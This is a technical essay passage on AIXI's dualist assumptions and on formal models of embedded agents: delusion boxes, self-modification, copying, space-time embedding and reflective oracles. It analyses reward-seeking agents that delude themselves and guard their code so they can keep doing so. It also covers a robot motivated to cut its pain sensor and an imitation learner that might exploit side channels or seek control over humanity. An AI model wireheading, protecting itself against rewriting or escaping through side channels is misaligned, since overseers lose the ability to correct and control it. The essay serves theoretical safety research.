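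Wyeth suspects that people are more like hardened AIXI. They see their hands move and hear themselves speak, but these are percepts. It is less clear whether people also remember the decisions behind their actions or reconstruct them afterwards. Wyeth calls this argument far from rigorous. If it is right, the survival of human dualists is evidence about hardened AIXI, not the original.

People could also give up their dualism. When electrodes in the brain change someone's behaviour, observers can conclude that thinking is physical. One commenter on Bensinger's essay pointed out that AIXI, by contrast, is "structurally unable to believe otherwise". Others doubted that belief in souls ever guided how people treated their bodies. Religious people wear helmets where heavy objects might fall, and they go to hospital when they are ill. One participant attributed this to the religious ban on suicide,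 but another replied that the ban does not explain why believers spend so much money and effort staying alive. Wyeth concedes that conscious belief may be the wrong level at which to compare people with AIXI. If believers in souls planned their lives much as everyone else did, history shows that dualist belief is harmless but leaves open whether dualist planning is.

### Pain and its substitutes

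A commenter on Wyeth's account of Hutter's argument said the dualists survived instead because damaging their bodies hurt. Another commenter pointed to people who cannot feel pain. Some go blind after poking themselves in the eye to see how others react, some die jumping off roofs to impress friends, and some lose a leg to infected sores after walking too long on an injured foot. The commenter concluded that nobody should cite people as proof that an agent can avoid such mistakes without a built-in penalty for bodily harm.

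This evidence counts against both sides. People who feel no pain know that their eyes and feet belong to them, yet some still injure themselves badly. Knowing that one is part of the physical world is therefore not enough for self-protection, and Bensinger can't use that knowledge alone to explain why most people avoid anvils.

Wyeth answered that designers can give AIXI an equivalent of pain by lowering its reward whenever it risks harming its body. Someone objected that it would be hard to explain to AIXI what its body is. Wyeth replied that this is unnecessary, because anyone who builds an approximation of AIXI must decide how it gets its rewards, and can connect damage sensors in the robot to the reward signal. AIXI would then receive pain signals long before it knew what they meant, and learn to avoid them as its model of the world improved. Wyeth also thought that a sufficiently intelligent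 and single-minded agent would protect itself without pain if engineers kept it safe until it knew enough.

A pain sensor, unlike the human supervisor Xia proposed, keeps working when nobody is watching. It may also protect AIXI from some dangers it has never encountered. Xia argues that an agent that has felt pain when approaching eight deadly things will predict the ninth "pretty darn well". Another commenter argues that this works because a rule that damage to the body lowers reward takes a shorter program than a list of known dangers with an exception for anvils.

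The strength of the pain signal matters, however. Suppose a robot has ten steps left and earns 0.5 at each. It can force open a door for an extra reward of 1, but this will crack its arm. Apart from any pain signal, the cracked arm would not affect its rewards. If the robot dies, the interaction ends, so death is worth 0.

| Pain per step from a cracked arm | Value of leaving the door alone | Value of forcing it | Value of living on if the arm cracks by accident |
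|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | −2 | −3 |

Without pain, the robot breaks its arm. Either level of pain prevents this, but at 0.8 a robot that accidentally cracks its arm would rather die than go on, for the reason Martin and colleagues identified in agents with only negative rewards. A pain signal also gives the robot a motive to cut the sensor's wire, much as people take painkillers, and the signal cannot help with dangers that give no warning.

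Rewards can therefore do much of what pain does for people. But designers would be adding them to make up for a false assumption, so the assumption isn't harmless on its own. Wyeth similarly writes that evolution must have patched such problems in people through pain, though apparently not very thoroughly.

### The inputs of a world model

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Hutter have argued that a boundary of some kind is unavoidable. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), they reply to six arguments that an AI trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. One, from Yudkowsky, is that to predict people well, the system may need a component that decides where to direct its attention, and this component might seek control over humanity to predict more accurately.

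In the paper's manuscript, Cohen and Hutter compare two models the component could have of its own actions. In Model N, the actions affect only the computation that produces the prediction. In Model M, they control a computer on Earth and can affect the world outside it. They argue that both models fit all of the component's observations so far and that Model N is much simpler, so the component will give Model M very little weight.

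One could object that Model M requires nothing extra, since the component already needs a model of the Earth to predict people, and the Earth contains the computer. Cohen and Hutter reply that the Earth contains only the action the component actually takes. To choose, the component must also work out what would follow from the actions it rejects. Its model therefore has to overwrite the state of one particular computer with each possible action in turn, and no law of physics specifies the rule for doing this. A model used to choose actions must have inputs and outputs, even though the real world has none. Cohen and Hutter call this a "fundamental entailment of acting at all" and deny that it reflects a dualist mistake.

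*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that agents must acquire a world model to pursue goals with a certain degree of flexibility, which supports the premise that acting requires a model. The inference that the model needs inputs is also sound, as long as "input" means only a place in the model for the action under consideration. Cohen and Hutter themselves allow an alternative in which the model predicts actions and observations together, and the agent works out what it would observe given each action.

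AIXI's boundary includes both a formal input and the assumption of a fixed physical channel. An agent can have the input without assuming the channel. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to start a long calculation. Its world model takes "start" or "don't start" as an input and predicts that starting will overheat the processor and shut the robot down. The model includes the robot's own processor and does not assume that the robot will still be choosing an hour later. AIXI's formula, by contrast, has an input for every later action and assumes that AIXI will be there to choose the best one each time.

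*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses Cartesian frames, mathematical structures that divide the world into an agent and an environment while leaving the agent embedded in that world. A Cartesian frame is like a table with a row for each thing the agent could do and a column for each thing the environment could do. Each cell contains the complete world that results, which can include the agent's hardware. The table treats the agent's options as formal inputs without requiring a physical boundary around the agent.

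Most of the critics' complaints are about the channel. Bensinger objects to a barrier that only sensory bits and action bits can pass through, and *Embedded Agency* objects to agents that are made of different stuff from their environment and interact with it only in fixed ways. Neither objection implies that an agent could choose without comparing actions. Soares's question about what a deterministic machine "could have done" does concern the input, but he was asking which overwriting rule is correct, not whether an agent needs one. For example, if two computers run the same program, it isn't obvious whether a model that overwrites one computer's action should also overwrite the other's.

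Comparing Model N with Model M also suggests that the channel assumption is not harmless. Both models have inputs, but only Model M includes side channels, the unintended physical effects through which a computation could influence the outside world. Cohen and Hutter argue that a component with Model N would have no reason to look for side channels, and they rely on this to conclude that imitation is safe. A component that used Model M, which is more accurate, could behave very differently.

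Hutter's other recent statements are compatible with Cohen's argument if one distinguishes inputs from channels. An agent can know that it is a physical object and still use a model with a place for its next action. In April 2025, Wyeth and Hutter wrote that it would presumably be important for an artificial general intelligence to be aware that it exists within its environment and that its computations obey the laws of physics. In November 2025, the month Hutter's paper with Cohen appeared in *AI Magazine*, Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, wrote that real agents are embedded in their environments.

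### Flaws that other agents share

The anonymous specialist who thought AIXI could handle action corruption granted that AIXI can't fully understand its own workings, but believed, without proof, that the same is true of every agent, including people. The specialist who compared AIXI to children agreed, and added that full self-understanding matters only for the most fundamental questions, like those that Kurt Gödel's theorems show a formal system cannot settle about itself. This specialist thought a rough model would do for most decisions about self-modification. Xia similarly argues that a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one.

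This is a good answer to the demand that an ideal agent contain an exact copy of itself. It doesn't address the assumption that nothing overwrites the policy, because that assumption doesn't come from a lack of self-knowledge. AIMU, another agent in Hutter's theory, knows from the start exactly how its environment responds to every action, but it plans as AIXI does and so also assumes that it will make every later choice. Bensinger, who had distinguished ignorance from bias, added that a clever agent can work on its own ignorance, but a bias may be permanent because the agent reasons with it.

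Rough self-models may also be better for predicting the effects of damage than of improvement. A commenter on Wyeth's discussion of the anvil thought that an approximation of AIXI could easily predict the effects of losing computing power, but not what it would achieve if it became ten times smarter and then repeated the process. Wyeth agreed that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand than decreases, and considers it an open question whether hardened AIXI could seek more computing power. People face the same difficulty, so the specialists' comparison is fair here.

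Wyeth defends AIXI by arguing that its competitors are no better. A direct implementation of AIXI probably could not take over the world, Wyeth writes, but neither could any other available approach. Many people expect agents based on language models to reach general intelligence, although the standard way of training language models does not address embeddedness. If roboticists can work around the problem as it arises, small changes to AIXI might be enough too. *Embedded Agency* partly supports this argument, since it finds dualistic assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

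This defence is reasonable as advice about what to build or study. But while a language model's training fails to teach it about embeddedness, nothing in that training prevents it from learning, from the many descriptions of computers in its data, that it is a program running on one. AIXI's definition rules out part of the corresponding belief. A mistake that every practical system makes may be forgivable in those systems, but it is still a flaw in a standard of perfect reasoning, which nobody claims a language model to be.

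If other agents share AIXI's flaw, that would excuse AIXI as an ideal only if no agent could avoid the flaw, as Xia argued against Bensinger. Some theorists are trying to show that agents can avoid it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) starts from agents that are computationally embedded in a world bigger than they are, unlike agents in traditional reinforcement learning, which don't face that constraint. The embedded theory of Meulemans and colleagues is another attempt. Wyeth's claim is therefore more accurate about engineers' methods than about theory.

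Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as an upper bound on what a superintelligent machine could achieve. Soares's precommitment game is a counterexample, so the bound can hold only for problems in which only the agent's choices matter.

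## Formal models of agents that the environment can kill, rewrite, copy or compute

Universal-AI researchers began to relax AIXI's separation between agent and environment before Bensinger and Soares published their criticisms in 2014. In papers from 2011 and 2012, Laurent Orseau of AgroParisTech in Paris and Mark Ring of IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, moved first the agent's code, then its memory, and finally the computation that runs it into the environment. People at MIRI knew this work. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview for MIRI's website, Muehlhauser (2013) asked Orseau about the "naive Cartesian dualism" that two of the papers addressed.

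Orseau sided partly with AIXI's defenders, agreeing that a dualist agent can foresee that it will lose its rewards if an anvil destroys its sensors and effectors. Orseau considered the usual framework safe as long as one can treat the robot's skull and brain as unbreakable, unageing and immune to heat, drugs and magnetic fields. If any of these assumptions fails, the agent's later choices may differ from those it expects to make.

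### Agents that rewrite themselves

In the earliest of these models, from *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, the agent can change its own code, which the environment can read but not alter. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes such an agent as mortal in the sense that it can turn itself into a program that no longer pursues its goal.

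LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a test for these agents, in which an agent can get an extremely high reward if it first turns itself into a simpleton, a program that can only repeat one default action. A utility maximizer accepts, because no other course yields as much reward. Suppose the agent now receives a reward of 0.5 per step and is offered 1 per step forever. A simpleton can't undo a mistake, so if a false offer would leave the agent with nothing, it should accept only when it thinks the offer is more likely genuine than not.

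Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function accounts for the consequences of self-modification and uses the agent's current utility function to evaluate the future. An agent that used its future utility function instead could get a perfect score by adopting one that any outcome satisfies. AIXI's formula does not account for the consequences of self-modification, because it assumes that AIXI will make every later choice.

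### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau next gave their agents a delusion box, a device that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent sends the box a program, which the box uses to alter the observation before the agent receives it. The box represents any shortcut a real machine might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. They compared four agents modelled on AIXI that differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

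| Agent | What it maximizes | With a delusion box | If the environment can also rewrite its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Its reward, as AIXI does | Sets its reward to the maximum | Acts as if its only goal were to keep its code intact |
| Goal-seeking | Its chance of seeing a goal achieved, preferably soon | Shows itself the goal achieved | Finds a safe place to use the box, or pursues the goal in the world |
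| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Shows itself a predictable sequence | Protects its code, but can't see threats while it uses the box |
| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it rules out | Does not use the box consistently | Protects its code so that it can go on learning |

The reward-seeking agent uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability that it does, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth more than $P$ per step, since the reward is 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth less than $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if a world without a box would always pay 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

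$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that otherwise earns 0.5 gives in by the time it is about 67% sure, and one that otherwise earns 0.9 gives in by the time it is about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so if it can fake the goal in three steps but would need ten to achieve it, a probability of $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128, is enough. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it makes fewer errors predicting a sequence it generates itself than it would while learning to predict a complicated world.

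The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by programming its own observations, because it already knows what it put into them. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the best suited to artificial general intelligence. Orseau later acknowledged that the 2011 version works only in deterministic environments. In a noisy one, it may mistake noise for information and watch television static forever. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter designed a successor for all computable stochastic environments. Both versions seek only to learn, so resisting the delusion box doesn't make them useful to people.

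In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) answered that an agent can keep another goal without deluding itself if it computes utility from its inferred model of the environment. Jimrandomh later recommended the same approach for AIXI. Both proposals face the same difficulty in defining such a utility function.

### When the environment writes the code

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment change the agent's program. Each action now includes a proposal for the agent's next program, and the environment returns the program that will actually run. The agent values an action $a$ after a history $h$ as follows:

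$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o,\,c}\rho(o,c\mid h,a)\,\Big[w\,u(h')+v\big(h',c(h')\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the agent's probability for the next observation $o$ and the next program $c$. The extended history is $h'$, its utility is $u(h')$, and $w$ is the weight of that step. The term $c(h')$, which replaces the "max" in AIXI's formula, is the action that the returned program will choose. A robot that expects radiation to turn it into a program that smashes equipment therefore counts the smashing when it decides whether to enter the room. Its history also includes the returned programs, so it records tampering.

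Ring and Orseau compared the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its program is the original one and 0 otherwise. In one case they considered, the agent's program can only be the original, which sets its reward to 1, or a simpleton, which makes the delusion box show a reward of 0. The reward is then 1 exactly when the code is intact, so an agent that maximizes reward behaves just like one that maximizes survival.

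Unlike an agent that drops an anvil on its own head, this agent guards its code so that it can go on deluding itself. But the argument assumes an agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau only expected a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. They called most of their results "statements" and supported them with "arguments", rather than presenting theorems with proofs.

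Caution can also stop the survival agent from learning. Suppose an environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, and then restores it. Once the agent believes this strongly enough, it never tries action 0 again, so it won't find out if the environment later stops deleting the program.

For the other agents, using the box can conflict with survival. The reward-seeking agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its observations alone, so it can still detect danger. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything it observes. It needs information from the world to live longer, but that information causes prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box.

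These models let the environment overwrite the agent's policy, but they keep part of the dualism because an infinitely fast device outside the world still executes the agent's code. Thinking therefore takes no time and gives off no heat.

### Two successors and one future reward

An environment that can write an agent's program into memory can also make copies of it. *The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) studies agents that occupy slots, which correspond roughly to robot bodies. Each slot holds one agent, and the environment can copy agents between slots or delete them. The copies do not interact, so the framework avoids the problem of agents that must predict one another.

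If AIXI has two successors, someone has to define whose future rewards count as its own. Orseau's candidates include the agent in the same slot, the first copy, all copies, and every agent with the same memory contents. Orseau compares these definitions by offering an agent a reward for an action that moves or copies it. If the agent refuses a large reward, something in the procedure does not preserve what the agent counts as itself.

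Two of Orseau's agents are versions of AIMU, the agent that knows its environment from the start. The copy-centred agent gives equal weight to the futures of all its direct copies. This weighting can represent either concern for all of them or an equal chance of becoming each. The slot-centred agent counts only the future of whoever occupies its present slot.

In the simplest case, a machine moves a robot's software to another body and immediately wipes the first. The copy-centred agent agrees whenever moving would bring more reward than staying, but the slot-centred agent never does, because its slot would be left empty. AIXI has no concept of slots and compares the rewards, as the copy-centred agent does.

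The agents disagree more when the original survives for a moment. Suppose that staying earns a reward of 1 per step. If the agent teleports, the copy in the new body gets 5 and carries on, while the original gets 0 and the machine then deletes it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Staying forever is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$. For the copy-centred agent, the value $V$ of teleporting at every step satisfies

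$$V=\tfrac12\,(5+0.9V)+\tfrac12\cdot 0$$

which gives a value of about 4.5.

| Agent | Value of always staying | Value of always teleporting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-centred | 10 | 4.5 | Stay |
| Slot-centred | 10 | 0 | Stay |
| AIXI, once it has learned the rewards | 10 | 50 | Teleport |

In general, if staying gives reward $R'$, teleporting gives reward $R$ and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the copy-centred agent teleports only if $R>R'(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. In this example, $R$ would have to exceed 11. AIXI teleports whenever $R$ exceeds $R'$, because it never expects to be the agent that the machine deletes. Every AIXI still running remembers only successful arrivals, just as a robot that has survived a dangerous bridge remembers only safe crossings. Orseau asks whether this is an "anthropic bias", a distortion that arises because only survivors can consider the evidence.

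People might make the same inference. Orseau imagines a deal in which a machine duplicates a sleeper. The copy on the left wakes in a blue room and receives $100,000, while the copy on the right goes to a red room and dies painlessly. Someone who has been duplicated on a thousand nights remembers waking in the blue room every time. Orseau asks whether that person should accept the deal again if the rooms will be swapped the next night.

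Training can also determine what an agent treats as its future. Orseau limited a slot-centred version of AIXI to environments with this kind of teleportation and gave it no information about slots. After a long enough period of being forced either always to teleport or never to, the agent kept doing the same by choice. Orseau describes this as identity defined by habituation.

In the most extreme case, an environment duplicates every agent at every step, showing 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. Together, the copies receive every possible sequence of observations, including those of winning a game of chess or driving across town. The copy-centred agent has no reason to prefer any action, because all actions lead to the same set of futures. Orseau leaves open what AIXI would do.

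*Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) instead treats copying as a decision about resources. An agent starts as a single copy and may make more at certain points. Its reward includes a penalty for running the copies and a bonus for the improvement in success that they bring. The designers score the copies together, so the agent doesn't have to work out which of them it will be.

### The agent as a string of bits

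In models of copying, an outside device still runs each agent. Orseau and Ring removed this device too in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They started from bounded optimality, a standard Stuart Russell proposed in 1995, which selects the program that performs best when run on a given computer, taking into account the effects of being slow. They combined this standard with a universal prior over environments and then embedded the agent in two stages.

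In the first stage, space embedding, the environment holds both the agent's code and its memory, but the outside device still runs the code. A formal exchange of actions and observations is no longer necessary, because the environment can write anything the agent perceives directly into the agent's memory. For every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no reward-seeking agent can match all others in every environment, even in the long run.

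In the second stage, space-time embedding, the environment also computes the agent. Orseau and Ring picture a Turing machine with several work tapes, one of which contains the agent. The machine treats this tape like any other, and how much computation the agent gets depends on the machine. The value of the agent is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

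and the best agent is

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

The symbol $\pi_t$ now stands for the bits in the agent's part of the world at step $t$, rather than for a rule that gives an action for every history, and $\pi_{<t}$ stands for the earlier contents of that part. The distribution $\rho$ gives the probability that the environment turns $\pi_{<t}$ into $\pi_t$. The utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1. The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains the strings of at most $\tilde l$ bits.

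Unlike AIXI's formula, this one maximizes only once, at the start. Everything afterwards follows from $\rho$. Without the length limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. The limit corresponds to the amount of code that programmers are prepared to write, and it applies only to the first step, since the program may grow later.

An agent is optimal in this sense if no other initial string within the limit leads to a higher expected utility. There are finitely many such strings, so at least one is optimal.

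Suppose the agent consists of two bits. Each later step has utility 1 if the first bit is 1, and these steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. At each step, a stray current has an even chance of permanently clearing the first bit, unless the second bit is set to protect it. The programmers think the second bit protects the first when set to 1 with probability 2/3, and when set to 0 with probability 1/3. Leaving the first bit unprotected gives an expected utility of $1/4+1/16+1/64+\cdots=1/3$.

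| Initial string | Value if 1 protects | Value if 0 protects | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 1/3 | 7/9 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/9 |
| 01 or 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimal agent is the string 11, which doesn't perceive, learn or choose anything.

Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life, a grid on which fixed rules switch cells on and off. The agent starts as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a particular pattern, its "heart", survives. If gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, the best initial square is the one expected to preserve it longest. With enough cells, the best square may need to learn where gliders come from and move out of their way.

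An embedded agent's calculations also change the world whose future it is calculating. Orseau and Ring score every string by what happens when the environment runs it, without giving the agent a method for handling this self-reference. The highest-scoring string may or may not reason about itself.

### Is there still an agent to theorize about?

Wyeth and Hutter grant that this last model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it makes so few assumptions that they "are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence". The two-bit example supports their doubt. The formula applies equally well to a robot, a virus or a rock, and the intelligence of the winning string depends entirely on the world and the utility function.

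In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau had already answered a similar complaint that the framework loses the essence of agency, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. Orseau replied that the ordinary framework also includes stones, since a policy may ignore its inputs and always output the same thing. A real machine could also spread itself over many computers, making it unclear where the agent begins and ends. Orseau said to "blame the real world" if this seems too difficult.

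The reply about stones only partly succeeds. The ordinary framework does include stones, but Hutter's theory also describes how its best agent learns and plans, and includes theorems on how quickly the agent's predictions improve. Orseau and Ring's formula identifies the best string by its results without describing how it works.

To find out how it works, one would need to know $\rho$. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Save the princess a tale of AIXI and utility* pointed out that if $\rho$ were Solomonoff's prior, the programmers would have to write a program without knowing how the computer works. The commenter doubted that this would produce any meaningful near-optimal agent and suggested modifying the prior. The two-bit example has a small version of this problem. If the programmers had no idea which setting protects the first bit, 11 and 10 would tie at 2/3. Orseau and Ring recommend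 putting everything people know about the world into $\rho$, but they admit that people understand far too little about it. They note, for example, that intelligent patterns can last a long time in our universe, partly because skulls protect them.

The model is much better as a standard for comparing programs, and it handles Soares's games correctly. In the precommitment game, the short program that wins Omega's cargo scores higher than AIXItl. In the Heating Up game, an agent that has the answer stored scores higher than one that overheats while calculating it. The formula also answers Soares's question about what a deterministic machine "could have done", since it defines the alternatives as the other strings that could have been in the memory at the start. The model therefore keeps one formal input but has no fixed channel between agent and world.

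Some boundary remains, because at the first step the initial string separates the agent from everything else. After that, $\pi_t$ may be only the part of the world that the utility function evaluates, and Orseau and Ring allow that part to be the whole environment. They conclude that only the processes that write the initial program, such as programmers, make a genuine choice, and they add that programmers are part of the environment too. But the formula does not model the programmers' own deliberation. They choose a string from outside, and $\rho$ predicts what follows, so the dualism now separates the designers, rather than the machine, from the world.

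Wyeth and Hutter's objection is therefore convincing if the model is meant to describe how an agent inside the world should reason, but not if it is meant to measure how well a program does there. An account of reasoning has to distinguish the agent's choices from its evidence. *Universal AI as Imitation* argues that a universal model of actions and observations together isn't yet a first-person agent, and that an update rule under which only observations count as evidence separates the agent from its environment.

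Benja Fallenstein and Soares of MIRI also took up the space-time model in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, which they presented at the 2014 AGI Conference. The paper is about the kind of reasoning that Orseau and Ring had left to the winning string.

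## Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses, and the reflective-oracle repair

Orseau and Ring gave up AIXI's framework to put the agent inside its world. Researchers at MIRI tried a smaller change, keeping AIXI's formula but enlarging its hypothesis class. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its present class, so its prior gives no weight to a world that contains a second AIXI. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, called this "a pretty fundamental flaw", because real environments can contain systems as powerful as the agent. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015) adds that a real agent can't be more powerful than the environment it is part of, whereas AIXI is always more powerful than its environment.

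### How hard AIXI is to compute

No computer can run AIXI, but there are degrees of incomputability. *On the Computability of AIXI* places AIXI and its parts on a standard scale:

| Level | What an ordinary computer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Calculate the answer to any precision and know when it has done so | A nearly optimal policy for an agent that knows its computable environment |
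| Lower semicomputable | Produce estimates that rise towards the answer, without knowing how far they still have to go | AIXI's mixture $\xi$ |
| Limit-computable | Produce estimates that may rise and fall but eventually settle, without knowing when | Solomonoff's probability for the next symbol |
| Beyond limit-computable | Nothing that is sure to settle on the answer | AIXI with an infinite future, as Hutter defined it, on some universal machines |

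Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit-computable to be useful as a guide to practical research. AIXI is not, partly because two actions can tie in value. A computer that keeps refining its estimates will eventually rank two unequal values correctly, but it may never establish that two values are equal. Hutter's formula for an infinite future also counts only histories that never end, and running a program, for however long, cannot confirm that it will go on forever. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI becomes limit-computable if it counts each reward as it arrives and accepts any action whose value is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best.

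They also proved that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Another program could then use it to run an environment that gives a reward of 0 until the agent deviates from that policy, and a reward of 1 at every step from then on. AIXI's class would contain this environment with some weight, say 1/1,000. AIXI follows its own policy, so it would get 0 forever. It learns to predict the results of its own policy, so its expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, would eventually fall below 1/1,000. But the environment would have predicted every percept correctly, so its weight would still be at least 1/1,000, and deviating would be worth at least that much. AIXI would therefore have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

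The result also explains why AIXI can't consider a world in which it watches another AIXI act. The percepts in that world would reveal the other agent's choices. Wyeth and Hutter note that any deterministic environment in AIXI's class is computable. So if the class contained this world, the world's program would compute AIXI's policy, which no program can do.

Computable agents have a similar gap. AIXItl takes far longer to choose each action than any program it considers, so none of its hypotheses can contain a second AIXItl. A Bayesian agent usually needs more computing power than the environments it considers.

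### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had met the same difficulty. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeat a game forever and learn about each other by Bayes' rule eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The theorem requires each player's prior to contain a grain of truth, which means it must give some probability to what the other players actually do. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for players who are unsure which strategies in the class their opponents follow.

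Small classes with this property are easy to find. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed step, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is a strategy of the same kind, so the class contains it. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

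### Why an ordinary oracle does not help

An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no computer can answer. A halting oracle, for example, determines whether a given ordinary program will ever stop. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor explain that Solomonoff induction needs one to avoid getting stuck on hypotheses that run forever without producing the next symbol.

With a halting oracle, the predictor becomes more powerful than its hypotheses, which are ordinary programs. Giving the hypotheses the same oracle doesn't make them as powerful as the predictor, because some of the new hypotheses also run forever, and the oracle can answer questions only about programs that don't use it. Otherwise, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will stop, then run forever if the answer is yes and stop if the answer is no, making either answer false. The predictor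 therefore needs a stronger oracle than its hypotheses have, and giving them the stronger one creates the same problem one level higher.

A weaker oracle might predict only whether a program outputs 0 or 1, and be free to give any answer if the program outputs neither. Fixed answers still fail, because a program could query the oracle about its own output and return the opposite. This program always outputs 0 or 1, so the oracle has to predict it correctly, but either fixed answer would be wrong.

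### How a reflective oracle stays consistent

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solved this by asking about probabilities and letting the oracle answer borderline questions at random. A question consists of a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$. It asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with a probability greater than $p$. The machine can flip coins and may put questions to the same oracle. An oracle $O$ is reflective if, for every such question,

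$$P(T^O(x)=1)>p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1$$

$$P(T^O(x)=0)>1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

Here $T^O$ is the machine running with the oracle, and the answers 1 and 0 mean yes and no. If $T$ always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle has to be right unless the probability is exactly $p$, in which case it can answer yes with any probability.

The standard example is a machine that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the machine outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

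| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that the machine outputs 1 | Answer the definition requires | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Above 1/2 | Always yes | No |
| Above 1/2 | Below 1/2 | Always no | No |
| Exactly 1/2 | Exactly 1/2 | Either | Yes |

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer yes to this question with probability 1/2, so the machine outputs 1 with probability 1/2. If the machine asked about 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7, so the machine would output 1 with probability 0.3.

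A reflective oracle's answers have to be consistent for every machine at once, including machines that query it about each other. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. The same kind of theorem is used to prove that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium.

The definition also covers machines that may never output anything. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any $p$ below 0.5 and no for any $p$ above 0.7. Either answer is allowed in between, so the oracle might switch from yes to no at 0.6. Its answers would then describe a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. They divide the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, which hides the fact that the machine sometimes runs forever. Leike and colleagues prove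 that no machine can use reflective oracles to decide in general which programs stop.

### AIXI with a reflective oracle

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor replaced AIXI's ordinary programs with machines that can consult a reflective oracle. They turn each machine that might run forever into one that stops:

1. Ask the oracle whether the original machine outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2.
2. Flip a coin. On heads, output the oracle's answer and stop.
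3. On tails, ask again with 3/4 if the answer was yes or 1/4 if it was no, and continue in this way, halving the remaining range each time.

If the oracle switches from yes to no at 0.6, its successive answers are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, .... The new machine outputs the first answer with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability $1/2+1/16+1/32+\cdots=0.6$.

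The reflective version of Solomonoff induction picks a machine with a reflective oracle at random, with shorter machines more likely. It works out the probability that the machine would have produced the data so far, keeps the machine with that probability, and otherwise starts over. Once it keeps a machine, it outputs that machine's next symbol. The chance of ending up with a given machine is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data, as Bayes' rule requires. The procedure is itself a machine with a reflective oracle, so it belongs to its own hypothesis class.

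This predictor can even handle an environment that always produces whichever bit the predictor assigns a lower probability. An ordinary predictor would keep being wrong, but the reflective predictor learns to give each bit a probability of 1/2. This is correct because the environment has to query the same oracle to determine which bit is less likely.

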